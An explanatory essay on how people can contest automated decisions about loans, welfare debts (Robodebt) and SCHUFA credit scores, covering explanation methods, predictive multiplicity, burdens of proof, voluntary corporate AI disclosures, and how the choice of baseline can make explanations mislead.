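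A person has a stronger case if she can show that she didn't deserve the decision. A student accused of cheating can sometimes show that she didn't cheat, but a borrower can't prove in advance that she will repay. Most lending disputes will therefore be about what the evidence supports.

### Why explanation methods find errors only nearby

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would expose errors by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the idea with German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans. They trained a decision tree that rejected an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. A counterfactual search found that the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Since asking for more money shouldn't make a borrower safer, the model looks wrong. (It was a poor model. The tree was right about 68%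 of the test cases, and approving everyone would have been right about 70%.)

The conflict shows that the tree got one of two nearly identical requests wrong. But its mistake may have been approving the larger request, in which case the applicant has found an error in someone else's decision rather than their own.

The paper proves the point using a model with a single feature between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals the feature, the approval threshold is 0.5, and the faulty model doubles any value below 0.5. The bank rightly refuses an applicant at 0.20, whose estimate is 0.40, but wrongly approves one at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. The refused applicant's counterfactual is accurate, and she is right to expect similar people to get similar results, but the bank was still right to refuse her.

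LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If its formula fits the model well and a weight has the wrong sign, some probability estimates near the person must be wrong. But those errors may not change any decision. If a model estimates someone's probability of repaying a loan at 0.90 when it is really 0.55, the bank should still approve the loan as long as both numbers are above its cutoff.

A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions under which a model almost always gives the same result. In the German Credit data, one rule it found combined a certain type of checking account record with a loan of more than 31 months. The model rejected all 83 training records that fit this rule. Ten of them also fit a rule the researchers had assumed to be sound, that people with enough savings should get such loans. This conflict shows that the model made errors about similar people, but not that it was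 wrong about the person contesting the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues arrange the possible findings in four levels, with the strongest grounds for reversal first:

| Level | What is wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person would repay | Further evidence about her that outweighs the rest |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her features support | Wrong values on file, or equally good models that disagree |
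| "Somewhere contestability" | The decision about someone similar is wrong | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule |
| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The probability estimate for someone similar is wrong | A LIME weight with the wrong sign |

The proof that an epistemically wrong decision implies an error somewhere nearby assumes that the values on file are correct, and in the loan case they are not. The bank's formula could be accurate for everyone, in which case LIME would find sensible weights around the applicant's recorded values even though her refusal was wrong. A reassuring explanation is therefore not evidence that the bank's record is correct.

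### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the decision maker's own standards. The least familiar is predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give the same person different results.

Suppose the software firm fits two formulas to the bank's past loans:

- Formula A: 50 + income − (10 × missed payments) − (0.5 × debt ratio)
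- Formula B: 50 + income − (15 × missed payments) − (0.2 × debt ratio)

It then tests them on four borrowers, using the threshold of 60:

| Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Score under A | Score under B | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20% | 80 | 86 | Yes |
| 20 | 2 | 40% | 30 | 32 | No |
| 30 | 0 | 50% | 55 | 70 | Yes |
| 35 | 2 | 10% | 60 | 53 | Yes |

Formulas A and B are each correct for three out of four borrowers. A new applicant earns 34,000 euros, has missed one payment and has a debt ratio of 40 per cent. He scores 54 under A and 61 under B, so whether he gets the loan depends on which formula the firm happened to sell.

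With real data, a developer can produce many equally good models by changing settings or the random numbers used in training. Suppose six of ten such models score a person below the approval threshold and four score her above it. If approval is the epistemically correct answer, six models are wrong, and if refusal is, four are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the smaller share is always a lower bound on the chance of error, provided the data on file are correct. They want decision makers to report this figure to the person affected, and to sample the models without looking at her features so that nobody can pick models that agree.

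The 40% is less decisive than it looks because it describes the procedure before the bank chooses a model. Once the bank has chosen one and refused the loan, the refusal is correct if it was the right answer, however many other models disagree. The bank may also have a good reason to prefer its model, in which case the argument fails. A split among models is a strong reason to review a decision but a weak reason to reverse it automatically, especially since some approved applicants will have had equally divided results. Agreement among models doesn't prove much either, because models trained on the same bad data can all make the same mistake.

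### Wrong data and missing evidence

Incorrect feature values are a much simpler ground for contesting a decision. If the applicant proves that she missed only one payment and the bank's own formula then gives her 60 points, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning the formula it uses for everyone. Similar errors arise when a record is out of date, contains the same entry twice or belongs to someone else with the same name.

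An error is a reason to reverse a decision only if correcting it would change the result. If the bank had recorded a debt ratio of 20 per cent when the true figure was 10, correcting that alone would raise her score only to 55. The bank should still fix the entry, but it would have no reason to reverse the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let people find out which errors matter by running a limited number of alternative inputs through the model.

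The third ground is neglected overruling evidence, facts that the model did not consider and that would change the result. An accused student might produce dated drafts of her essay. A borrower who really did miss two payments might show that both fell in the month her employer went bankrupt, and that she now has a permanent job. If 90% of people with that history repay, the new evidence makes the refusal wrong, even though it was correct given the bank's three features.

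Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also prove that optimal predictions based on more evidence never lead to more normatively wrong decisions on average. The proof gives wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equal weight, which is appropriate only if the threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 80% chance of repaying, and the bank's threshold is 79%. The bank approves them all, and 20 default. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 50, with chances of 78% and 82%. The bank refuses the first group, of whom 39 would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 9 default. It now makes 48 mistakes instead of 20, but has fewer defaults, which is why it set a high threshold. So more evidence serves the bank's aims but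 does not necessarily protect applicants from wrongful refusals.

The borrower's evidence is also hard to assess in practice because the bank has no model of how bankrupt employers affect repayment. She has to argue that her evidence matters, and an official has to judge it. Applicants will submit only what favours them, which is no reason to ignore a payslip or a court record, but the bank will reasonably want to verify it.

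### What a single counterfactual leaves out

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person "can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They require this information to be enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily enough to overturn the decision. They then ask which errors a counterfactual explanation would reveal.

A counterfactual explanation could reveal discrimination if it mentions the right characteristic. Suppose an employer's software rejects a man called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the second counterfactual even though it isn't the smallest change. A search designed for recourse would never return that counterfactual, because such a search looks for things people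 can change, and people can't change most of the characteristics that employers are forbidden to use.

Checking every such characteristic takes many counterfactuals, because characteristics can affect a decision in combination. A woman who isn't white might still be rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but get an interview as a white man. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations to test, five give 31, and ten give 1,023.

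A counterfactual may also be only part of the case a person needs to make. It could have helped Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test, to know that a better score would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his illness lowered the score and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might not.

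Other decisions go wrong because a pattern that holds for most people doesn't hold for the person being judged. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the prediction is reasonable for most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If he learns that the prediction depended on his diet, he can explain why it probably doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows a good deal of medicine.

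### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field and has seen earlier disputes. The applicant could enter her details as she knows them, including one missed payment. The model would return 60, and since the bank had refused her, she would know that its file or calculation was wrong. An explanation chosen by the bank might not show her this.

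Companies have to limit the number of questions a person can ask, because the answers can reveal the model or private information about others. The invented bank's formula has only four unknown numbers, the starting value and three weights. Someone who received exact scores could work out all four by asking four well-chosen questions. They would need more questions if the bank answered only "approved" or "refused". For example, it would take about five to find, to the nearest 1,000 euros, the income between 30,000 and 60,000 euros at which the result changes. Each answer would reveal far less about a model made of hundreds of decision trees, so a bank with a complicated model has less reason to refuse a few questions.

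*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a similar right, which people could use before going to court and without seeing the model's internals. Stewart argues that an applicant who is told her risk score was 0.73 understands the result but cannot verify it or produce evidence against it. In his survey of 168 legal cases, people without access to evidence almost never won. However, only 11 of those cases had been resolved, and he warns that the pattern almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court.

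Querying one person's file is a poor way to find indirect discrimination. Someone has to compare many people's results, as in the Apple Card inquiry. Stewart cites the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against iTutorGroup, which settled for $365,000 in 2023. The agency could compare results across applicants, which allowed it to show that the company's software screened out older ones.

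### Where the two accounts differ

Freiesleben and colleagues call counterfactual explanations insufficient for contesting a decision, while Huang and Grote think the right ones can be useful. Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between the proof needed to justify a review and the proof needed to show that a decision was wrong. For example, evidence that a model treats larger loans as safer may well justify a review, even though it can't establish that a particular refusal was wrong.

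Huang and Grote also disagree with Freiesleben and colleagues about whose standards count. Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision makers to their own principles, on the grounds that most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court. This gives an applicant a powerful argument against a bank that wants to lend to reliable people. But if the bank's model uses race because race improves its predictions, she has no argument, since the decision may be correct by the bank's own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also object on ethical grounds, but leave those objections aside, whereas Huang and Grote's first example is the use of forbidden characteristics.

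The appeal to the bank's own principles also assumes that the bank wants to find its mistakes. A bank loses business when it turns away a good borrower, but the profit on a small loan may be less than the cost of paying an employee to spend an hour on the complaint. Huang and Grote more realistically treat the relationship as adversarial. Both teams, however, leave it to the affected person to find the error and show that it exists.

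### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on people to disprove its results. It averaged people's annual income across fortnights, although the law based most benefits on what a person had earned in each fortnight.

Take the woman who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six, when she claimed benefits. Suppose claimants could earn 300 dollars a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lost 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. She was entitled to the full amount. But the software spread her earnings evenly over the year, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so it calculated an overpayment of 0.5 × 700 = 350 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. She would get a bill for 4,550 dollars that she didn't owe.

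Her file would not reveal the mistake, because she did earn 26,000 dollars. A counterfactual explanation would show that she would owe nothing if she had earned 7,800 dollars or less that year. This accurately describes the software, but it would probably persuade her that she had earned too much. LIME would show that a higher income leads to a larger debt, which sounds sensible. Entering other incomes into the software would not help unless she could also enter when she had earned the money.

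To contest the decision, she needed to know that the government had averaged her income and that the law did not allow it to treat the average as proof. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) argues more generally that even an accurate description of an algorithm's logic does not reveal whether the algorithm complies with the rules that apply to the decision.

Her payslips were what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. But she had to find them, sometimes years after leaving the job, and if she couldn't, the average stood. Before the scheme, officials had generally contacted employers themselves to check such discrepancies. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million.

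From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in favour of individuals in several cases, finding that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, so no court reviewed the method, and the government kept averaging other people's incomes until November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. It expected large savings from the scheme, so it had a financial interest in not finding the error.

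The state eventually bore the cost, which SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts at more than 2.4 billion dollars after several class actions. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government planned to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests.

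*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator of a system should have to show that a contested decision was fair and followed the rules. Robodebt is a good argument for this when the state demands money, because the state can obtain records more easily than the person it is charging. For a loan, splitting the burden seems fairer. The applicant can say which payment isn't hers, and the bank can produce the document that links that payment to her.

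### What a fair procedure adds

A person with perfect information can still fail to overturn a decision if no one is required to consider the challenge. Stewart lists four obstacles besides not knowing the reasons: having an explanation but no evidence, having evidence but nowhere to take it, having a forum that lacks standards for deciding, and winning a challenge that leads to no correction.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They classify such rights along two axes. A law can set out the steps and deadlines in advance (a "contestation rule") or merely declare that people may contest a decision (a "contestation standard"). It can also regulate only the procedure, or specify the grounds on which a person should win. The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions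 is close to a bare standard because it leaves most of the details open.

One of their case studies, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, is much more specific. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days. Within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, it must correct the bill or explain in writing why it thinks the bill is right. Until then, it may not try to collect the disputed amount. The Act also lists what counts as a billing error, so the cardholder knows what she has to show. A similar rule in Australia would have stopped the government from collecting a disputed Robodebt until someone had answered the objection.

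For an automated decision, the procedure would need four things.

*Designing for Contestation* (2021) uses administrative law as its model, where the notice of a decision also includes instructions for requesting a review. Someone contesting a bank's decision should not have to search its website for the address.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for short, published timelines and warns against treating an institution's failure to respond as a denial. Otherwise, a bank could reject a challenge by never answering it.

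A person contesting a decision needs a reviewer who can change the result and who is assigned the right kind of review. *Designing for Contestation* distinguishes merits review, which asks whether the decision was right on the facts, the law and policy, from judicial review, which asks only whether the process was lawful. The applicant with a stranger's missed payment on her file needs merits review, while the woman with the Robodebt bill could use either. Many submissions to an Australian consultation, analysed in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), also stressed that the reviewer should be independent of the original decision maker. An internal review is faster and probably good enough for a clerical error, but a bank is poorly placed to judge whether its own formula discriminates.

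A person who contests a decision should get a reasoned reply that answers their objection. If an applicant's objection concerned a second payment, for example, "We have reviewed your application and confirm our decision" would leave them unable to tell whether anyone had checked that payment.

When a challenge succeeds, the institution should also look for other cases with the same problem. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that contesting one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. The Australian tribunal's rulings could have had both effects in 2017.

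### A checklist by type of error

No refusal letter could cover every possible mistake and stay readable, so the bank could include the values on file, the score and the threshold in every letter, and supply the rest on request.

| What may have gone wrong | What the explanation must contain | What it would show in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Every value used, with its source and date | The second missed payment came from another woman's account |
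| Wrong calculation | The points for each feature, or a chance to run the true record through the model | The software deducted 20 points per missed payment instead of 10 |
| Wrong rule | The rule in plain words, and the law or policy it is supposed to apply | The bank counted payments that were too old under its own policy |
| Missing evidence | A list of what the bank considered, and a way to submit more | Nobody considered the applicant's new permanent job |
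| A pattern that doesn't fit the person | The main factors, and why the bank thinks they predict default | Her income looks low only because she was on parental leave |
| A forbidden characteristic | The result with that characteristic changed, and results for comparable groups | Women with similar finances score lower than men |
| An arbitrary choice of model | The share of equally good models that give a different result, and how the bank sampled them | Four models in ten would have approved the loan |
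| A mistake by the human who used the score | The score, the official's own reasons and a record of what she considered | The loan officer never opened the payslips |

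## What do companies disclose by choice, and what does it bind them to?

A company may explain its automated decisions even when it isn't required to. The invented bank could publish principles about fair lending, describe its model in a technical document or add a line of explanation to each refusal, and it could later change or delete any of these.

Most voluntary disclosure takes one of five forms. Unless a law has since made the disclosure compulsory, nobody can demand it and the company decides what it includes. The table lists the other three differences between a right and a disclosure.

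| | Does it concern the individual case? | Who can check it? | What follows if it is false or missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published principles | No | Hardly anyone, if the promise is vague | Bad publicity at most, in most cases |
| Model and system cards | No | Researchers, as far as they can test the model | Criticism, or a penalty where a law now requires the document |
| Notices inside a product | Yes | Researchers who know the real cause | In the EU, a possible fine where the law requires the notice |
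| Released source code | No | Programmers, but they can't confirm that the company runs the same code | Usually nothing |
| Products sold as explainable | Yes, if the deployer passes the explanation on | The deployer or independent testers | Action over false advertising, or a contract claim by the deployer |

### Published principles

In 2018 Google published a list of AI principles, in which it promised to design systems that provide "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". It replaced the list in February 2025, without needing anyone else's agreement. News reports focused on the dropped pledge not to build weapons, but Google also removed the promise of explanations and appeals. The new list refers instead to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

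IBM says in its principles that new technology "must be transparent and explainable". But IBM often develops software for other companies to use, and a bank that buys it decides what to tell applicants. IBM could keep its commitment by giving the bank excellent explanation tools, and the bank might still send applicants a one-line refusal.

### Model cards and the Transparency Index

A model card is a short document in which a developer reports what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018. They wanted developers to report accuracy separately for different groups, such as women and men. A system card covers a whole product, including its safeguards.

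If the software firm in the loan case published a card for its formula, the card would not include the applicant's two missed payments. But a researcher might notice from it that the firm had never tested the formula on people who had recently moved to the country.

The best-known cards describe large AI models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of these models on how much they disclose. It covers 100 kinds of information about how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. In the first edition (2023), the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average was 37 that year, 58 in 2024 and 40 in December 2025, a drop that Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025)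 calls significant.

IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while the image generator Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that these two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks.

The fall in the average probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers revised their questions between the two editions and the mix of companies changed. In 2024 every company in the index had submitted a report about itself. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that only seven of the thirteen did so in 2025, and the researchers had to compile the other six reports themselves. The missing reports can't explain the drops for OpenAI, from 49 to 35, and Meta, from 60 to 31, because both companies submitted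 reports. Tougher questions may account for some of their losses.

Developers that sell only to other businesses disclose much more than the rest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that the four such companies earned, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. This is probably because business customers ask questions before they buy, and some need the answers to meet their own legal duties. People who are rejected partly because of a model's output don't have this bargaining power. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

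The index measures system-level disclosure. A developer could score 95 without a single rejected applicant learning why a model had ranked her last.

### "Why am I seeing this?"

Notices inside a product address the individual user. Facebook's ad explanations are the best-studied example, because anyone can buy an ad. Researchers who place one know whom they asked Facebook to target, so they can check whether the explanation matches their request. People outside a bank can't check its explanation of a loan refusal this way.

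Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues published the comparison in 2018 in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They recruited 35 volunteers, mostly through colleagues and family, and used a browser extension to collect 26,173 ads with their explanations. They then ran 135 ad campaigns aimed at these volunteers, 96 of which reached at least one of them.

In 79 experiments, the researchers combined two or three targeting criteria, and every explanation named only one. When the criteria were of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook always named the more common one. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it mentioned video games. An advertiser could exploit this. If a lender had targeted people interested in both debt relief and video games, Facebook would probably have told them only about video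 games.

Some explanations were misleading as well as incomplete. In 65 experiments, Andreou and colleagues chose no location, yet Facebook told every volunteer that the advertiser might have wanted to reach people in the place where the volunteer lived. The researchers did not think this was deliberate. When advertisers used information from a data broker, such as a person's income level, Facebook named the broker but not the information.

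A sample of thirty-five volunteers is enough to show that Facebook's explanations could be incomplete, since one example proves it. The sample is weaker evidence of the exact rule Facebook used to choose what to mention.

Facebook stopped offering advertisers the data brokers' categories in 2018 and added detail to the notices in 2019. In 2023 its parent company, Meta, began to include information in them about how machine learning uses people's activity to select ads. Advertisers also increasingly let Meta's software choose the audience, so even a complete and accurate list of an advertiser's criteria would explain less now than it would have in 2018.

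Explaining ads to users is no longer voluntary for the largest platforms in the EU. Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act has required them to tell users the main parameters used to decide who sees each ad and, where possible, how to change those parameters.

### Source code and products sold as explainable

Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. Programmers soon found labels that recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. The company said it used the labels only for statistics, and removed them. The published code left out the trained weights and the training data, so outsiders could not work out why a particular post ranked where it did. In the version X released in January 2026, a neural network does most of the ranking. The ranking depends on the network's trained weights, so reading the surrounding code reveals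 little about why hardly anyone saw a user's post.

Other companies sell explanation software to lenders. They say it finds the principal reasons for a refusal, which US law requires lenders to state. In a study first published in 2022, FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford tested tools from seven companies on credit models of varying complexity. In one test, they changed the features that a tool had identified as the main reasons for a refusal and checked whether the predicted risk fell more than when they changed features at random.

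Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to the decision, even in complex models. Others did much worse, and no tool was best at every task. The companies had agreed to take part, so the seven products tested may not have included the weakest on the market. The tools have changed since 2022, but the 2026 experiment with correlated features by Bank of England staff suggests that the difficulty remains, so a lender that buys "explainable AI" still has to test it on its own model.

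### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA used to protect its scoring formula and now advertises it. In October 2022 it launched an online simulator that covered 1,800 combinations of factors. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said the simulator made the scoring principle comprehensible for the first time (Basic Thinking, 2022). The formula was still secret at that point, and the official reason was to prevent manipulation. A year before the launch, a German court had referred the dispute over SCHUFA's scores to the EU's highest court, where SCHUFA lost in December 2023.

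SCHUFA planned to introduce a simpler score in late 2025 but, as BIIA reports, postponed it because too few companies had adopted it. It launched on 17 March 2026. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, notes that consumers can calculate it themselves. SCHUFA publishes the points for each of the twelve criteria, and these five are among them (the figures for payment defaults come from Expatica):

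| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100, for a settled default | 264, for none |
| Account and credit card inquiries in the past year | 0, for three or more | 117, for none |
| Age of current address | 0, for up to seven months | 94, for 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0, for under six months | 81, for 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0, for under three months | 69, for 20 years or more |

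Publishing the points lets people criticise them precisely. For example, someone might move house after 20 years and replace her only bank account, also 20 years old, and her only credit card, which is 15 years old. She would lose 94 + 69 + 81 = 244 points, more than the 164 she would lose for a settled payment default.

SCHUFA justifies the address criterion by citing statistics that people who moved recently are more likely to have trouble paying. This may be true on average but wrong for someone who moved for a better job. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes complaints from a consumer who asked what his home had to do with his finances and from a man with more than 300,000 euros in liquid assets and no debts who scored 695. SCHUFA does not collect data on people's wealth, so his savings could not raise his score.

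#### Which score does the lender see?

A person can check their new SCHUFA score and still be refused because a company used a different one. SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of its score customers had switched to the new score, including eight of the hundred largest. It expected about half to have switched by the end of 2026, and the rest have until the end of 2028.

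In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA runs other models besides the new score. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that one is a separate score for mortgages. Companies can get extra credit data on request, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), and SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less open than it claims. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) argues that the special scores undermine the transparency SCHUFA advertises.

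SCHUFA advertises that individuals and companies now "see the same score", so that people can talk to their bank adviser on an equal footing. The claim can be true of the new score and still mislead a mortgage applicant whose bank uses a different one.

The privacy group noyb has a separate complaint about the data behind the scores. It accuses SCHUFA of keeping old records in a "shadow database" for longer than the law allows and leaving these records out when people ask for their data. noyb announced in September that it would sue. SCHUFA replied that this is a separate archive, which it needs for legal records and for developing and checking scores (Hesse, 2026, *Streit um „Schattendatenbank“*).

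#### Did the courts bring about the change?

SCHUFA says it introduced the new score because consumer behaviour has changed since 2016, when the previous scores date from, and because people want transparency and control over their data. It does not mention the lawsuits. SCHUFA released the simulator before the 2023 judgment, so it had already decided to reveal some information. But the legal pressure probably influenced how much it revealed, since a company that may have to explain millions of scores has a reason to choose a formula that is easy to explain.

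Schaaf reports in *Schufa* (2026) that, since 20 November 2026, the law has required SCHUFA to disclose the factors that most influence its score. In a lobbying statement on an earlier draft of the law, SCHUFA asked for at least six months to prepare, because it would have to store about 500 million scores with their criteria for a year. vzbv still wants to know whether the new rules cover every score that lenders buy.

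People who want the old score explained have to rely on the courts. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA must explain how it arrived at someone's score if certain conditions are met. taz's *Schufa muss transparenter werden* (2026) reports that consumers have to prove these conditions are met, including that the score put a contract at risk. This is hard to prove because the applicant usually doesn't know how much the score counted, while the lender does. The court sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) warns against dismissing the rulings as out of date just because SCHUFA is replacing the score.

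### Are the promises marketing?

A promise can attract customers and still be sincere. It looks like mere marketing if the company withdraws it once it becomes inconvenient, interprets it narrowly when it would apply, or never measures whether the promise was kept.

Google withdrew its 2018 promise of explanations and appeals. The promise may have been sincere, but Google was free to drop it at any time.

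Companies have also interpreted their voluntary commitments narrowly. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on all new "significant" models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published one about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. That interpretation was defensible, but OpenAI alone decided whether it was correct.

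A bank that promised explanations could publish how many refused applicants asked for reasons, how many received them and how many refusals it then reversed. Companies rarely publish such figures. They may instead point to charts of how a model works. Huang and Hooker warn that these charts can reassure boards and regulators while biased decisions continue.

The claim that companies make these promises to forestall regulation is harder to test because it concerns their motives. It would be more convincing if a company had cited its own promise when arguing against a law. The White House commitments were meant to last until rules on the same subjects took effect, so the companies at least accepted in writing that such rules might come. In its request for six months, SCHUFA was asking for time rather than trying to stop the law. In both cases, the companies may still have hoped for milder rules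 in return for their openness.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

Companies sometimes disclose information voluntarily years before a law requires it. Facebook explained ads to users long before the Digital Services Act made this mandatory, and developers published model and system cards well before January 2026, when California began requiring a report with each new frontier model. Lawmakers could see from these examples that such disclosure was possible. Experts can also use documents that few affected people would read, for instance to learn that a developer never tested a hiring model on older applicants.

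A public statement can also create a legal risk, because in the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. The company had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used images of only about 100,000 people. IntelliVision agreed to an order that forbids such misrepresentations. It paid no fine, but breaking the order could lead to one.

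The FTC continued to bring such cases after the change of administration. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, when a test on general text had found it 53% accurate. In December 2025, however, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr, as part of the new administration's policy of removing burdens on AI companies. The protection people get from a company's promise therefore depends partly on the priorities of the agency that enforces it.

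Both successful cases concerned claims that someone could test, unlike a general statement such as "We believe in explainable AI." Suppose the invented bank advertised that it tells every refused applicant exactly how it calculated her score. If it didn't, an authority could prove the claim false with a few of its refusal letters.

Similarly, under EU consumer law, a company that says it is bound by a code of conduct can be liable for breaking a commitment in it only if the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". The breach must also be likely to affect a consumer's decision about a purchase or contract. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

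These rules protect the loan applicant better than many other affected people because she is the bank's would-be customer. Suppose instead that she applies for a job, and the employer rejects her using software whose developer falsely advertises that it explains every result. The employer may be able to sue the developer over the claim because it bought the software, but she bought nothing from either of them. An authority might stop the advertising, but she would still need a different law to find out why the employer rejected her.

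## Can an explanation mislead the person who receives it?

A company that invents a reason for refusing a loan misleads the applicant, and an authority with access to its files may be able to prove that the reason was false. A company can also mislead her with reasons that are true and correctly calculated, because most explanation methods let the company make several choices.

### One refusal, two main reasons

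The SHAP calculation compared the applicant's 50 points with the average of 65 for all applicants, and in that comparison her missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. The bank could also compare her with the people it approved. Suppose they average 55,000 euros in income, 0.2 missed payments and a debt ratio of 30 per cent, which gives them an average score of 88.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
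|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −25 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −18 |
| Debt ratio | +5 | +5 |
| Total difference | −15 | −38 |

Both lists are correct. But if the bank uses the second comparison and tells her only the main reason, that reason will be her income, and she may never find the missed payment that belongs to someone else.

Researchers call the comparison group the baseline. US credit rules accept a comparison with people who barely passed, but that still leaves a choice of which of those people to include. In the simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the main reason given for an applicant's result switched from late payments to use of credit when the baseline narrowed from a broad sample of people who barely passed to those with payment histories like hers. She was using 53% of her available revolving credit, compared with an average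 of 27% in the narrower group.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that US adverse action notices must report the real grounds for a refusal, because they are partly meant to discourage discrimination. Otherwise a lender that refused someone because of her race could name a harmless reason instead. This argument rules out invented reasons, but it doesn't establish which baseline an honest lender should use.

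The baseline can also make discrimination look smaller. Suppose hiring software deducts 10 points from every woman, and half the candidates are women. The average deduction is then 5 points, so a woman appears to lose only 5 points for her sex when she is compared with the average candidate instead of with men. An employer defending its software would probably prefer the average as the baseline. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the advantaged group and calls the choice "deliberate and consequential".

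### How often do explanation methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation but weighed against it according to another.

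The researchers then trained a neural network on data about 4,937 criminal defendants and explained its predictions with six methods, including LIME and SHAP. In ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the features that one method ranked high tended to rank low under the other for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features than on the defendants' data, which had seven. But LIME and SHAP ranked the parts of images almost identically, so how much the methods disagree depends on the task.

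In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The sample was small, but the participants knew the methods far better than a loan applicant would.

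Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. The bank's formula and SHAP, for example, give the applicant's debt ratio opposite signs. A data scientist who sees both figures can work out why they differ, but an applicant who receives only one doesn't know that the other exists.

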